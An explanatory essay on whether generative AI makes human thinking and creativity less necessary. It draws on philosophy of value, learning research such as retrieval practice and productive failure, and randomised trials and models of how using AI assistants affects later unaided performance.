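# Does generative AI make human thinking and creativity less necessary?

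## What does it mean to say that AI makes human thinking less necessary?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. People now use it for work that until recently required human thought, such as essays, designs, programs and even mathematical proofs. Some of them conclude that human thinking and creativity are becoming less necessary. Others find that conclusion wrong, dangerous or irrelevant. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "necessary".

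The journalist James D. Walsh wrote in New York Magazine about Wendy, a first-year student who had a chatbot plan her paper. In the passage that Longreads (2025) reprinted, the chatbot gives her topic sentences and bullet points, she fills them in, and the five pages earn a good grade. Wendy told Walsh that she likes writing and that there is "beauty in trying to plan your essay", because you learn a lot by finding a thesis and deciding what belongs in each paragraph, but she wanted the grade more. According to Bilger's *As AI Replaces Learning, Concerns Grow*, her paper was about critical pedagogy, the educator Paulo Freire's philosophy of how social and political forces shape learning. In lines that The Verge quoted, Walsh asked her about the irony of using AI for a paper on how learning "makes us truly human", and she wasn't sure what to make of the question.

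Something is necessary for an end if the end cannot come about without it, so a claim that something is necessary is incomplete unless the end is specified. For example, we can't say whether Wendy's own planning was necessary without saying what for.

Her planning was not necessary for the result, since the paper was finished and graded without it. But it may well have been necessary for her ability. If students learn to argue by planning arguments, a student who skips the planning misses that practice, however good the outline she receives. Thinking may also be necessary for a good life, because perhaps a person who works things out lives better than one who only receives the answers, even when the answers are the same.

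People who say that AI makes thinking less necessary usually mean that it is less necessary for producing a result. Those who object can also be right, because they usually mean that people still need to think in order to be capable or to live a good life.

### Delegation and offloading

Wendy's use of AI is an example of delegation, which means having AI do thinking that one would otherwise do oneself. Delegation is a recent form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, the old habit of using anything outside the head to reduce the mental work a task takes. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), give the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone to announce an appointment. Armitage and Redshaw, in *Can you help me?* (2024), point out that people were handing mental work to one another long before they had devices, for instance by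 asking someone for a reminder.

A chatbot can take over more of a person's thinking than a diary can. A diary stores an appointment, but its owner still decides whom to meet, whereas a chatbot can choose the thesis of an essay as well as store it. How much someone uses AI is therefore a poor guide to how much thinking they delegate. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, imagines two people who each call on AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate the core argument. Ru also separates carrying out a step from steering the work. Someone can let AI search, draft and calculate while still setting the question and the standard of evidence, and someone else can do most of the steps themselves but take the whole framing of the problem from AI.

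Real cases often mix replacing thinking with supporting it. Fortune (2025) described a psychology student, Lily Brown, who has ChatGPT help outline her essays because she struggles to put the pieces together. She also used its summaries to get through philosophy readings that had "felt like a different language". The help with outlines replaces work she finds hard and could have practised, but the summaries may have helped her read texts she would otherwise have given up on.

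### Instrumental and final value

Something has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. A bus ticket has only instrumental value. Happiness is the usual example of something with final value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask what is good about pleasure. Eventually we reach something about which we can only say that it just is good, and that thing is good for its own sake. Wendy's grade starts a similar chain. It is good for getting a degree, which is good for getting a job, and so on until she reaches something she wants for itself.

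Many philosophers use "intrinsic value" for what this discussion calls "final value". Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against conflating the two. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains that intrinsic value depends on a thing's internal properties, while final value is the value a thing has as an end. Some philosophers hold that a thing can have final value without having intrinsic value.

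Learning could have both instrumental and final value. Knowing how a vaccine works helps a parent make a decision, and it may also be good for its own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes knowledge and understanding, as well as experiences of achievement and self-expression. The list doesn't prove that these things have final value, but it shows that the idea was familiar in ethics before generative AI.

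### New to the person, new to the world

Most psychologists define creativity as the production of something both new and valuable. The value condition excludes things that are new but worthless, such as a meaningless string of letters that nobody has typed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) reports that some philosophers reject this condition, citing ingenious new methods of torture as a counterexample. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds that a creative idea must be surprising.

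An idea can be new to the world or new only to the person who has it. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. As far as anyone knows, Shakespeare was the first to make this comparison, but it is still new to the girl. Boden counts both as creative, and calls Shakespeare's idea historical creativity and the girl's psychological creativity.

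AI affects the two senses differently. If a chatbot produces a good idea that nobody has had before, the world has the idea, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the chatbot was "really" creative. But people can't delegate having an idea of their own. If the girl had got her comparison from a chatbot, she would have learned a fine image without creating anything.

### The argument and the replies to it

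With these terms in place, the case for "less necessary" goes as follows.

1. AI can produce the result.
2. So the result no longer needs a human thinker.
3. So people will delegate the thinking.
4. So they have less reason to learn.

An Inside Higher Ed columnist had a friend whose child was struggling with the language of a Shakespeare play. The friend gave ChatGPT the difficult passages and got sensible explanations in plain English. When the columnist objected that the child would then have no experience of interpreting Shakespeare, the friend answered, "Why should kids have to know that anyway?"

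Each inference in the argument needs more support. Even if AI can produce an essay, a person still asks for it and decides whether to accept it. The columnist worried that people cannot easily spot a wrong answer on a subject they don't know. More reliable AI reduces this problem but does not eliminate it entirely, since someone still has to want one essay rather than another. However, asking and accepting take far less thought than writing, so the claim that the result needs no human thinker holds for a large part of the work.

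Whether people will then delegate depends on what they stand to lose. *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning* (Dickinson and Marshall, 2026) describes two students from the same focus group who both used AI on their coursework. The maths student had an exam coming on similar material, so saw a need to study and do the assignment properly. The computing student's module had no exam, and she let AI structure her entire assignment on "autopilot" and did not get a good mark. Two students are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that delegation depends partly on what AI can do and partly on what teachers choose to mark.

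The clearest account of how AI can weaken the reason to learn is a small economic model in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the model, a student divides effort between research and writing. Both produce knowledge, and writing also produces the essay, which is better if the student knows more. So even a student who cares only about the grade learns something. If AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves it, so that incentive disappears and the student puts less effort into both research and writing. Dickinson and Marshall write that a student with a chatbot can now produce the work "without any of the learning".

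In the same model, however, Contractor and Reyes also let the student use AI as a tutor. The student then learns more from the same effort spent reading and searching, and so has more reason to study. The claim that AI gives students less reason to learn fits AI that writes the essay, but may be quite wrong about AI that explains the reading.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents another model, which extends the worry from students to everyone else. In this model, people who make the effort to learn gain knowledge about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge their community shares. Good decisions require both kinds of knowledge. Accurate AI advice makes the effort less worthwhile, so people contribute less, and in the worst case the shared knowledge eventually vanishes. This happens only if the advice passes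 a certain level of accuracy and people cut their effort sharply in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical appraisal, notes that summaries of the model often omit these conditions. The model is useful as a theory of what could happen.

Critics of the argument have three main replies.

- **Delegation weakens ability.** The essay may not need the student's thinking, but the student needs the practice, and will sooner or later face a task without AI or an AI answer that calls for judgement. This worry now produces headlines such as the South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026). It is a factual claim, and researchers can test it by taking the AI away.
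- **Creativity depends on learning.** Making new combinations of familiar ideas takes, in Boden's words, "a rich store of knowledge in the person's mind". She mentions the cartoonists who drew Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor, as a newt. To invent that joke, or even to get it, one has to know something about politics, about newts and about what Livingstone was said to keep in his aquarium. Someone who leaves all such knowledge to a chatbot has little to combine.
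- **Thinking and work are part of a good life.** This reply can grant that AI does the task perfectly well. A writer in Prospect asks whether there is value in human beings performing the tasks that make societies function, when machines may soon do many of them better. Those who answer yes do not think the value lies only in getting the tasks done.

### Why the value of learning matters

The replies about ability and creativity mostly defend learning as a means to something else. They hold as long as people need the ability, or the ideas, for a purpose that AI cannot serve in another way, so better AI could weaken them. For example, a student who learns to argue only to catch a chatbot's mistakes has less to gain from learning this once the chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

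If learning has only instrumental value, it becomes less valuable as AI supplies what it used to lead to. The loss may be uneven, because AI supplies only some of the results of learning. A chatbot can write an essay on Freire for Wendy, but it cannot understand Freire for her. *Learning in the Age of AI*, a personal essay from 2025, compares learning to art, where the artist's transformation can matter as much as the finished work, and concludes that learning on this view remains valuable because it changes the person. It also argues, on practical grounds, that AI is probably already better than beginners at the skills they have, but that it is less clear whether AI is better at what those skills become after years of practice.

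If learning is also valuable for its own sake, it can become less necessary without becoming less worth doing. Recordings let people hear music at home without anyone playing an instrument. People who had played only to hear music no longer had a reason to play, but those who found playing worthwhile in itself still did.

Even if learning has final value, it is still an open question how much it is worth and which kinds of learning have that value. If Wendy saves an hour on an outline, she might spend it with a friend, and friendship is also on Frankena's list. Whether learning has final value at all is a philosophical question that test scores cannot answer.

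### How to read an effect size

Test scores are relevant to the claim that delegation weakens ability, but six points on one test may mean more than six points on another. Researchers therefore often divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

Suppose students who practised without AI average 60 points on a later test, with an SD of 20, and students who practised with AI average 54. The effect is (54 − 60) ÷ 20 = −0.3 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student from the AI group would stand at about the 38th percentile of the other group, rather than the 50th. That is a real difference, but the two groups still overlap heavily. The same six-point gap would be an effect of −0.6 SD in a group whose scores had an SD of 10, so interpreting an effect size requires knowing who took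 the test.

The same effect size can have different causes. Suppose a survey shows that heavy users of chatbots score 0.3 SD below light users. This is a correlation, meaning that two things vary together. The chatbots may have weakened the heavy users' ability, weaker students may rely on chatbots more, or students with paid jobs may study less and delegate more because they are short of time. In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide who gets AI. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in ability, diligence and even things nobody thought to measure, so a later gap too large to be due to chance is the effect of giving people AI.

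A randomised trial that gives some people AI measures the effect of having access to it, which can differ from the effect of using it. If a third of the students given a chatbot ignore it, their scores still count in the AI group's average. If the researchers then compare students who used it as a tutor with those who had it write for them, the result is only a correlation, even within a randomised trial, because the students chose how to use it.

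## How does doing your own thinking build ability?

The worry that delegation weakens ability rests on the claim that people learn to do something mainly by doing it. Psychologists were testing this claim long before chatbots existed. One of their best-known experiments compared rereading a text with trying to recall it.

### Recalling and rereading

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates four periods to learn a short passage. One group read the passage in all four periods. Another read it in three and spent the fourth writing down everything they could remember. A third group read it only in the first period and spent the other three recalling it. Nobody told the students what they had got wrong or left out. Half of each group took a final recall test five minutes later, and the other half took it after a week.

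| How the group spent the four periods | Times read, on average | Confidence of remembering (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading four times | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Reading three times, recalling once | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Reading once, recalling three times | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

Students who only reread the passage remembered the most after five minutes. After a week, the order had reversed, and students who had read the passage about three times remembered 50% more than those who had read it fourteen times, a very large difference (1.26 standard deviations). The students who only reread were the most confident that they would remember the passage.

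Recalling part of a passage helps more than seeing all of it again, and Roediger and Karpicke give several overlapping explanations. Recalling the passage is practice at what the final test requires, while rereading it is only practice at reading. Recalling may also connect the memory to other things the student knows, or create more ways to retrieve it. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, and it concerns short texts remembered for a week. But the point about practice applies directly to delegation, because a student who has a chatbot plan every essay gets practice at asking for plans rather than making them.

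### Performance and learning

If the researchers had stopped after five minutes, they would have recommended the worse method. Bjork and Bjork (2011) explain such reversals in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* by distinguishing performance from learning. A teacher can observe performance during practice but has to infer learning, which is a lasting change in knowledge or skill.

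In their theory, every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it connects to everything else the person knows. A hotel room number has high retrieval strength during the stay but low storage strength, so most guests have forgotten it a month later. Performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength, but storage strength slows forgetting and makes relearning quicker.

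According to the theory, practice adds more storage strength when retrieval strength has dropped. Someone who tries to recall a page after forgetting some of it gains much more than someone who rereads it right away, when the material is still easy to bring to mind. So the conditions that make practice go smoothly are often poor for learning.

Bjork and Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow practice down but help people retain more, such as spreading study over several days or mixing different kinds of problem. In one experiment they describe, students learned formulas for the volumes of unusual solids. A week later, those who had practised the kinds mixed together solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one kind at a time. In another, people learned to recognise the styles of twelve painters. Mixing the painters' works helped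 them identify new paintings, yet most participants said afterwards that seeing one painter at a time had taught them more.

People also learn more from producing an answer than from being shown it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Bjork and Bjork write that people who look up something they could have worked out "rob" themselves "of a powerful learning opportunity". Before chatbots, students could look up a formula but rarely the solution to their homework. Now they can look up almost any answer, so they can miss many more of these opportunities.

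However, difficulty helps only if learners have the background to respond to it successfully. Otherwise it is simply an obstacle, which AI can remove, as ChatGPT's summaries may have done for Lily Brown, the psychology student who struggled with her philosophy readings.

### Failing before being taught

*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes evidence that students can learn from problems they cannot solve, if teaching comes afterwards. In a 2012 study, Kapur gave ninth-grade students in Singapore the yearly goal counts of three footballers over twenty years and asked for a formula to show who was the most consistent. The players had the same average and the same range, so the students had to look for another measure of spread and were, in effect, trying to invent the standard deviation.

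The students worked for forty minutes without guidance. Each group produced about six solutions, but none found the standard formula. Their teacher then compared their attempts and taught them the formula. In other classes the same teacher explained the formula first, using worked examples, and then set the footballer problem as an exercise.

The next day, the students who had failed first could calculate a standard deviation about as well as the others, but they were better at explaining why the formula has the form it does and at adapting it to a kind of problem nobody had taught them. Kapur and Roll argue that failed attempts bring out what students already know and where it falls short. A student who has added up the differences between years and seen the total grow with every extra year can see why the formula divides by the number of years, a step that a student who has never tried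 just has to memorise.

The study compared whole classes, which might have differed in other ways. But Kapur and Roll also report a meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies, covering 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. On average, students who tried first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding and on applying ideas to new problems, but no higher on carrying out procedures. The benefit was smaller for younger children, and little of the evidence comes from outside science and mathematics.

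The method depends on the explanation that follows students' own attempts, so these results do not support leaving them to struggle alone. A student who works on a problem for half an hour before asking a chatbot to explain it may be doing something quite similar, but if she asks in the first minute, she gets the same explanation without the preparation.

*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) offers a more general way to compare study activities, based on what students visibly do. In the passive mode, they only take material in, for instance by listening. In the active mode, they do something with it, such as underlining. In the constructive mode, they produce something that goes beyond it, such as an explanation in their own words. In the interactive mode, they do this with someone else. Chi and Wylie hypothesize that students learn more with each step from passive to interactive.

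On this view, what a student does with a chatbot matters more than whether she has one open. Reading an essay it wrote is passive, while writing her own explanation and asking it for objections is at least constructive. Visible behaviour is an imperfect guide to how someone is thinking, since people can take notes with their minds elsewhere, so Chi and Boucher (2023) distinguish physical from cognitive engagement in *Applying the ICAP Framework to Improve Classroom Learning*.

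### Why a clear answer feels like understanding

The feeling of having understood is unreliable, so people may not notice if delegating makes them learn less, and may keep doing it. Bjork and Bjork point out that rereading a chapter makes it familiar, and that readers mistake this familiarity for comprehension. Cues on the page can also make material come to mind easily, but those cues will be missing in the exam.

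Chatbots probably make this worse. Singh (2025) argues in *Helping Learners Think Deeply In A World Where AI Can Think For Them* that well-organised, comprehensive answers create an illusion of comprehensive understanding. A student who pieces together a solution to a programming problem from forum posts and a video keeps running into things she doesn't understand, whereas a finished answer has no such interruptions. It reads smoothly because the chatbot writes well, which doesn't show that the reader could have produced it.

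An experiment with 704 people suggests that such misjudgements affect how much people delegate. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had participants practise fractions with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their own skill. The message roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer and improved their scores on a later test without AI. Offering points for using less help had no detectable effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores.

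If participants had delegated only to save effort, the points should have helped at least as much as the message. It seems more likely that many had not realised what they were losing by relying on the answers. But the points may have been too small a reward to matter, and the message may have worked partly by making people feel watched.

### When does handing work over do harm?

In *Offloading?* (2026), the psychologist Paul Kirschner says he thinks "cognitive offloading" is the wrong term for most of what people do with AI. He reserves it for cases such as writing down the intermediate steps of a calculation, which frees working memory for the rest of the problem. When someone asks AI to summarise an article or draft an email, the AI also does the selecting, ordering and reasoning, which Kirschner calls outsourcing.

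Kirschner uses "offloading" more narrowly than most. The term usually also covers outsourcing, which is close to what this discussion calls delegation. It is hard to tell the two apart by looking at the tool. Kirschner lists calculators among the tools that support thinking and, a few paragraphs later, among the devices to which people outsource it. Both descriptions can be right, because arithmetic is a minor step in an engineer's reasoning but the whole exercise for an eight-year-old learning to multiply.

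Outsourcing is not always harmful, and Kirschner accepts that it is useful for routine emails and first-pass summaries. The harm comes from lost practice, so it depends on whether the person needed the practice. A tourist who has a phone translate a menu loses nothing she cared about, but a student of Italian who has it translate her homework misses the practice the homework was meant to give her.

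Delegation is harmless when the task was never meant to teach the skill. It is also fairly safe when the person already has the skill securely, though they may not keep it. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is AI making us stupid?* that people need practice both to acquire a skill and to keep it. Researchers use "never-skilling" for failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it, and "deskilling" for losing a skill through lack of practice. An expert who delegates everything still risks deskilling, and Cash and colleagues consider it an open question how much a high starting level protects against this.

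### Why people might give up sooner

Lost practice explains why people might become worse at a task, but not why they might stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) observed this loss of persistence in trials where people tended to skip more problems after losing access to an AI assistant. The researchers suggest two mechanisms.

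If AI answers every question within seconds, people come to expect that speed, and five minutes of unaided work begins to feel excessive. Liu and colleagues compare this to the way people get used to better circumstances and stop being satisfied with what they had before. Each delegated task makes the next unaided one feel like more effort, which makes delegating it more attractive.

The other concerns what people know about themselves. Someone who gets stuck, keeps going and solves the problem learns that being stuck is often temporary. A person who asks for the answer at the first obstacle doesn't learn this, so she may give up on problems she could have solved.

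Liu and colleagues suggest these explanations but did not test them. The change in expectations fits their experiments better, because the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and two of the three experiments used fractions, which adults have already studied at school. Losing a sense of what you can do, or failing to develop one as a child, probably takes longer. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Telling people how long a question normally takes should help if the problem is their expectations about time, but a few unaided successes should help more if they don't know their own ability.

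Someone who rarely works unaided has little evidence about her ability, so she could misjudge it in either direction. Like the overconfident students who reread their passages, she might overestimate how much of an explanation she will remember. She might also underestimate her chances with a problem that looks hard.

### A mathematical model of the long run

All these mechanisms work over minutes or weeks, and their effects might accumulate or cancel out over decades. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) explores this with equations. Its three variables are fluid intelligence (X), the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems; crystallised intelligence (Y), the knowledge and skills a person has acquired; and the capability of machines (Z). The model has no variable for any particular skill or for how much a person relies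 on AI.

Without AI, the yearly changes are:

ΔX = s₁ − aX + bY

ΔY = s₂ − cY + dX

(The letters are simplified from the original.) The terms s₁ and s₂ are constant yearly inputs. The terms −aX and −cY reduce each ability in proportion to its level, so a person has to keep replacing what they lose. The term bY is how much knowledge helps reasoning. The term dX is how much new knowledge reasoning produces, and it represents the idea that people learn by thinking.

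In the worked example by Jolakoski and colleagues, s₁ = 7.566, a = 0.2086, b = 0.1026, s₂ = 2.568, c = 0.1353 and d = 0.1320. A person starts at age 20 with both abilities at 100, on a scale like that of IQ tests. In the first year:

ΔX = 7.566 − 20.86 + 10.26 = −3.03

ΔY = 2.568 − 13.53 + 13.20 = +2.24

Reasoning falls to 97.0 and knowledge rises to 102.2. Putting these values into the equations gives 94.8 and 103.8 after the second year. The yearly changes keep shrinking, and reasoning settles at about 87.7 and knowledge at about 104.5. The modellers chose the coefficients to imitate ordinary ageing, in which reasoning declines earlier than knowledge.

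AI enters by changing a, b, c and d. Each change has a maximum size, which the modellers choose, multiplied by a factor H that rises from 0 towards 1 as machines become more capable relative to people:

H = R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1), where R is machine capability divided by human capability

Jolakoski and colleagues use benchmark scores to set R at about 0.54. This makes H about 0.08, which means AI has 8% of its maximum influence. If AI and people were equally capable, R would be 1 and H would be 0.5, so stronger AI makes every effect larger, whether good or bad.

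Suppose that AI at full strength would increase the drag on reasoning (a) by 50% and the contribution of reasoning to knowledge (d) by 25%. For a person who has settled at 87.7 for reasoning and 104.5 for knowledge, the continuous-time version of the model predicts that reasoning at first falls by about 0.86 points a year while knowledge rises by about 0.28. An early study of this person would therefore find that AI was helping her learn. But as her reasoning weakens, it contributes less to knowledge, and she ends up with reasoning 5.8 points lower and knowledge 4.1 points lower than before.

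The result changes if AI does more to help reasoning produce knowledge (d). With the same 50% increase in drag, a 70% boost to d leaves reasoning 2.1 points lower but knowledge 3.4 points higher. With a 120% boost, reasoning rises by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2. In some settings, AI weakens d so much that knowledge no longer settles at any positive level once machines are capable enough.

The modellers varied their assumptions about whether AI strengthens or weakens each link. They did not fit these assumptions to data, because they know of no record that follows people through many years of AI use. So the model cannot show whether AI will make people less able. It does give a reason not to judge the long run by early gains, just as it would be a mistake to judge study methods by a test after five minutes.

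Its assumption that AI can change fluid intelligence at all is also open to doubt. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. Decades of attempts to train basic abilities have mostly improved only people's performance on the training task. A lack of practice may therefore do little to lower these abilities, although schooling does seem to raise them modestly, and nobody yet knows what offloading thinking from early childhood would do. On this view, a person who delegates her writing for years may become a worse writer but remain just as able to learn to write.

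## What do experiments find when the AI is taken away?

In randomised trials, researchers give some people an AI assistant, then take it away and compare how well the groups perform on their own. In some of these trials the people who had used AI did worse, as expected if people learn by doing the work themselves, but in others they had learned more than the people who hadn't used it. Researchers can test these effects over minutes or weeks, but not yet over decades.

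### Fractions and reading passages

Liu and colleagues ran three such trials with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems. Those in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved. The other two trials followed the same design. The table shows results on the final three problems, which everyone did without AI.

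| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Difference | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% | 1% |

The first trial's estimate of the harm is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, because they wanted only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still reach three by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants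 who were removed from the control group.

For the second trial, the researchers first tested everyone on three easy fractions and excluded about 12% of each group based on their scores. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up only about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). The gap in skipping could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

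The reading trial found clear gaps in both performance and persistence, but it was the smallest of the three trials. Across the trials, the evidence that people did worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner. There was also no penalty for skipping, so the trials show little about whether people would give up on something that mattered to them.

At the end of the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. This pattern alone does not establish that asking for answers harms performance or that asking for hints is safe.

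However, the remaining 12%, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had help from AI. Having the assistant available can hardly have improved their fractions skills if they didn't use it. More likely, those who chose not to use it were more able or more motivated to begin with, and those who asked it for answers may have been less so. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but three easy questions can miss such differences.

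### Other trials in which AI users did worse

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a similar loss among Turkish high-school students in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). They divided 839 students into three groups for maths practice. One group had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, another had a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and the third had no AI.

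Students with the open chatbot solved more practice problems than the control group, which had no AI. But they scored 0.19 SD lower than the control group on a later exam without AI, according to Contractor and Reyes, who converted the results to a common scale. Students with the guarded tutor scored about the same as the control group (−0.01 SD). Maier and colleagues add that the students with the open chatbot did not recognise that their performance had suffered.

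Students did not choose their chatbot in this trial, so the difference between the two versions is good evidence that giving students answers does harm. But the guarded tutor only prevented that harm, since its users did no better in the exam than the control group despite having more help.

Experienced adults can also do worse once the AI is taken away. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could explain concepts, read code and find errors.

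The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, the largest gap was on finding errors. Anthropic attributes this to programmers without AI running into more errors and learning by fixing them. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance, so on average they learned much less and saved little or no time.

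More than half of these programmers had at least seven years' experience, so the trial tested how people who can already program learn a new tool. Beginners might fare differently. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged people to let the AI write the code.

Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, studied people for longer and without a task to hand in. They asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used Google with its AI summaries turned off. On average, the ChatGPT group did worse on a knowledge test afterwards, especially on questions that required judgement, such as evaluating two meal plans. ChatGPT tended to offer finished solutions rather than principles, so someone could follow its meal plan without learning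 why the plan was good. Its users also explored the subject less widely.

Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025) is a randomised trial of how much undergraduates retain after doing coursework with AI. Liu and colleagues cite it as showing a lasting loss, which their own trials could not show because they tested people only minutes after the AI was taken away.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) compared the brain activity of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Other researchers cite it as evidence that people engage less when AI helps them write, but Liu and colleagues count it among the studies limited by small samples. Even in a large sample, lower brain activity during an easier task would show only that people were doing less at the time, not that they had lost any ability.

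### Trials in which AI users did as well or better

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone could read an introductory text and search the web. Half could also use AI, and about 70% of them did. The students then took a short test without help.

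Students in the control group answered 56% of the questions correctly, and those allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD. Since many of them ignored the AI, the estimated effect on those who used it was larger, at 0.41 SD. A week later, all the students took another test and wrote another essay, both unannounced and again without AI. Those who had been allowed AI were still ahead by 0.21 SD on the test (p = 0.068) and 0.24 SD on the essay (p = 0.083). Both results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05), so the lasting gain is less certain than the immediate one.

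Even the immediate gain may be somewhat overestimated, because some students broke the rules during the first test, and more of them were in the AI group. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the gain to 0.15 to 0.27 SD, depending on how they are identified. The researchers found no rule-breaking in the second session.

Nor is theirs the only positive result. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other randomised trials in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The average includes the trial by Bastani and colleagues, and it conceals large differences:

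- Dental students in Wuhan who trained for a week with ChatGPT and videos did 0.67 SD better on a test of practical skill than those who had only the videos.
- Young beginners in a programming course did 1.67 SD better while they had AI, but no better on a test immediately afterwards.
- Students reviewing construction engineering gained 0.86 SD when they followed a structured way of questioning the AI, but only 0.09 SD when they used it as they liked.

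Several of these trials used tutors that researchers had built or adapted for the purpose, so 0.19 SD does not estimate the effect of an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes also counted only trials with students, which left out both Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin. Including their negative results would probably have lowered the average.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found no harm either, in a trial of 1,174 adults in Argentina who were outside education. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem and had to study several sources of information, work out what was wrong and write a reply. AI improved the replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among those with more.

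Immediately afterwards, participants had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of the case without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the control group, and the less educated did slightly better (0.17 SD). This counts against the idea that people take in nothing when AI does much of the work. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so someone whose assistant had found the cause only needed to remember it. Cruces and colleagues did not test whether these people could diagnose a new problem by themselves.

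### How the same chatbot can help and harm

In the model by Contractor and Reyes, AI adds to a student's learning when it tutors her and reduces it when it writes her essay. The equations show what decides which effect is larger. If she puts effort R into research and effort W into writing, her knowledge K and the quality of her essay E are, in simplified notation:

K = pR + qW

E = W + sK

Here p and q are how much she learns from each unit of research and writing, and s is how much her knowledge improves the essay. She values each unit of knowledge at v and each unit of essay quality at g, which might reflect the grade. Effort costs her R²/2 + W²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. She does best by choosing:

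R = p(v + gs)

W = q(v + gs) + g

The grade (g) appears in both equations because it rewards reading as well as writing.

AI used as a tutor raises p, which raises R. If AI writes the essay, g drops out and she chooses only R = pv and W = qv.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p, q and g are all 1, s is 0.5, and tutoring raises p to 1.5. The table shows how much two students learn, one who values knowledge as much as essay quality (v = 1) and one who values it twice as much (v = 2).

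| How the student uses AI | Knowledge if v = 1 | Knowledge if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| As a tutor only | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| To write the essay only | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| For both | 3.3 | 6.5 |

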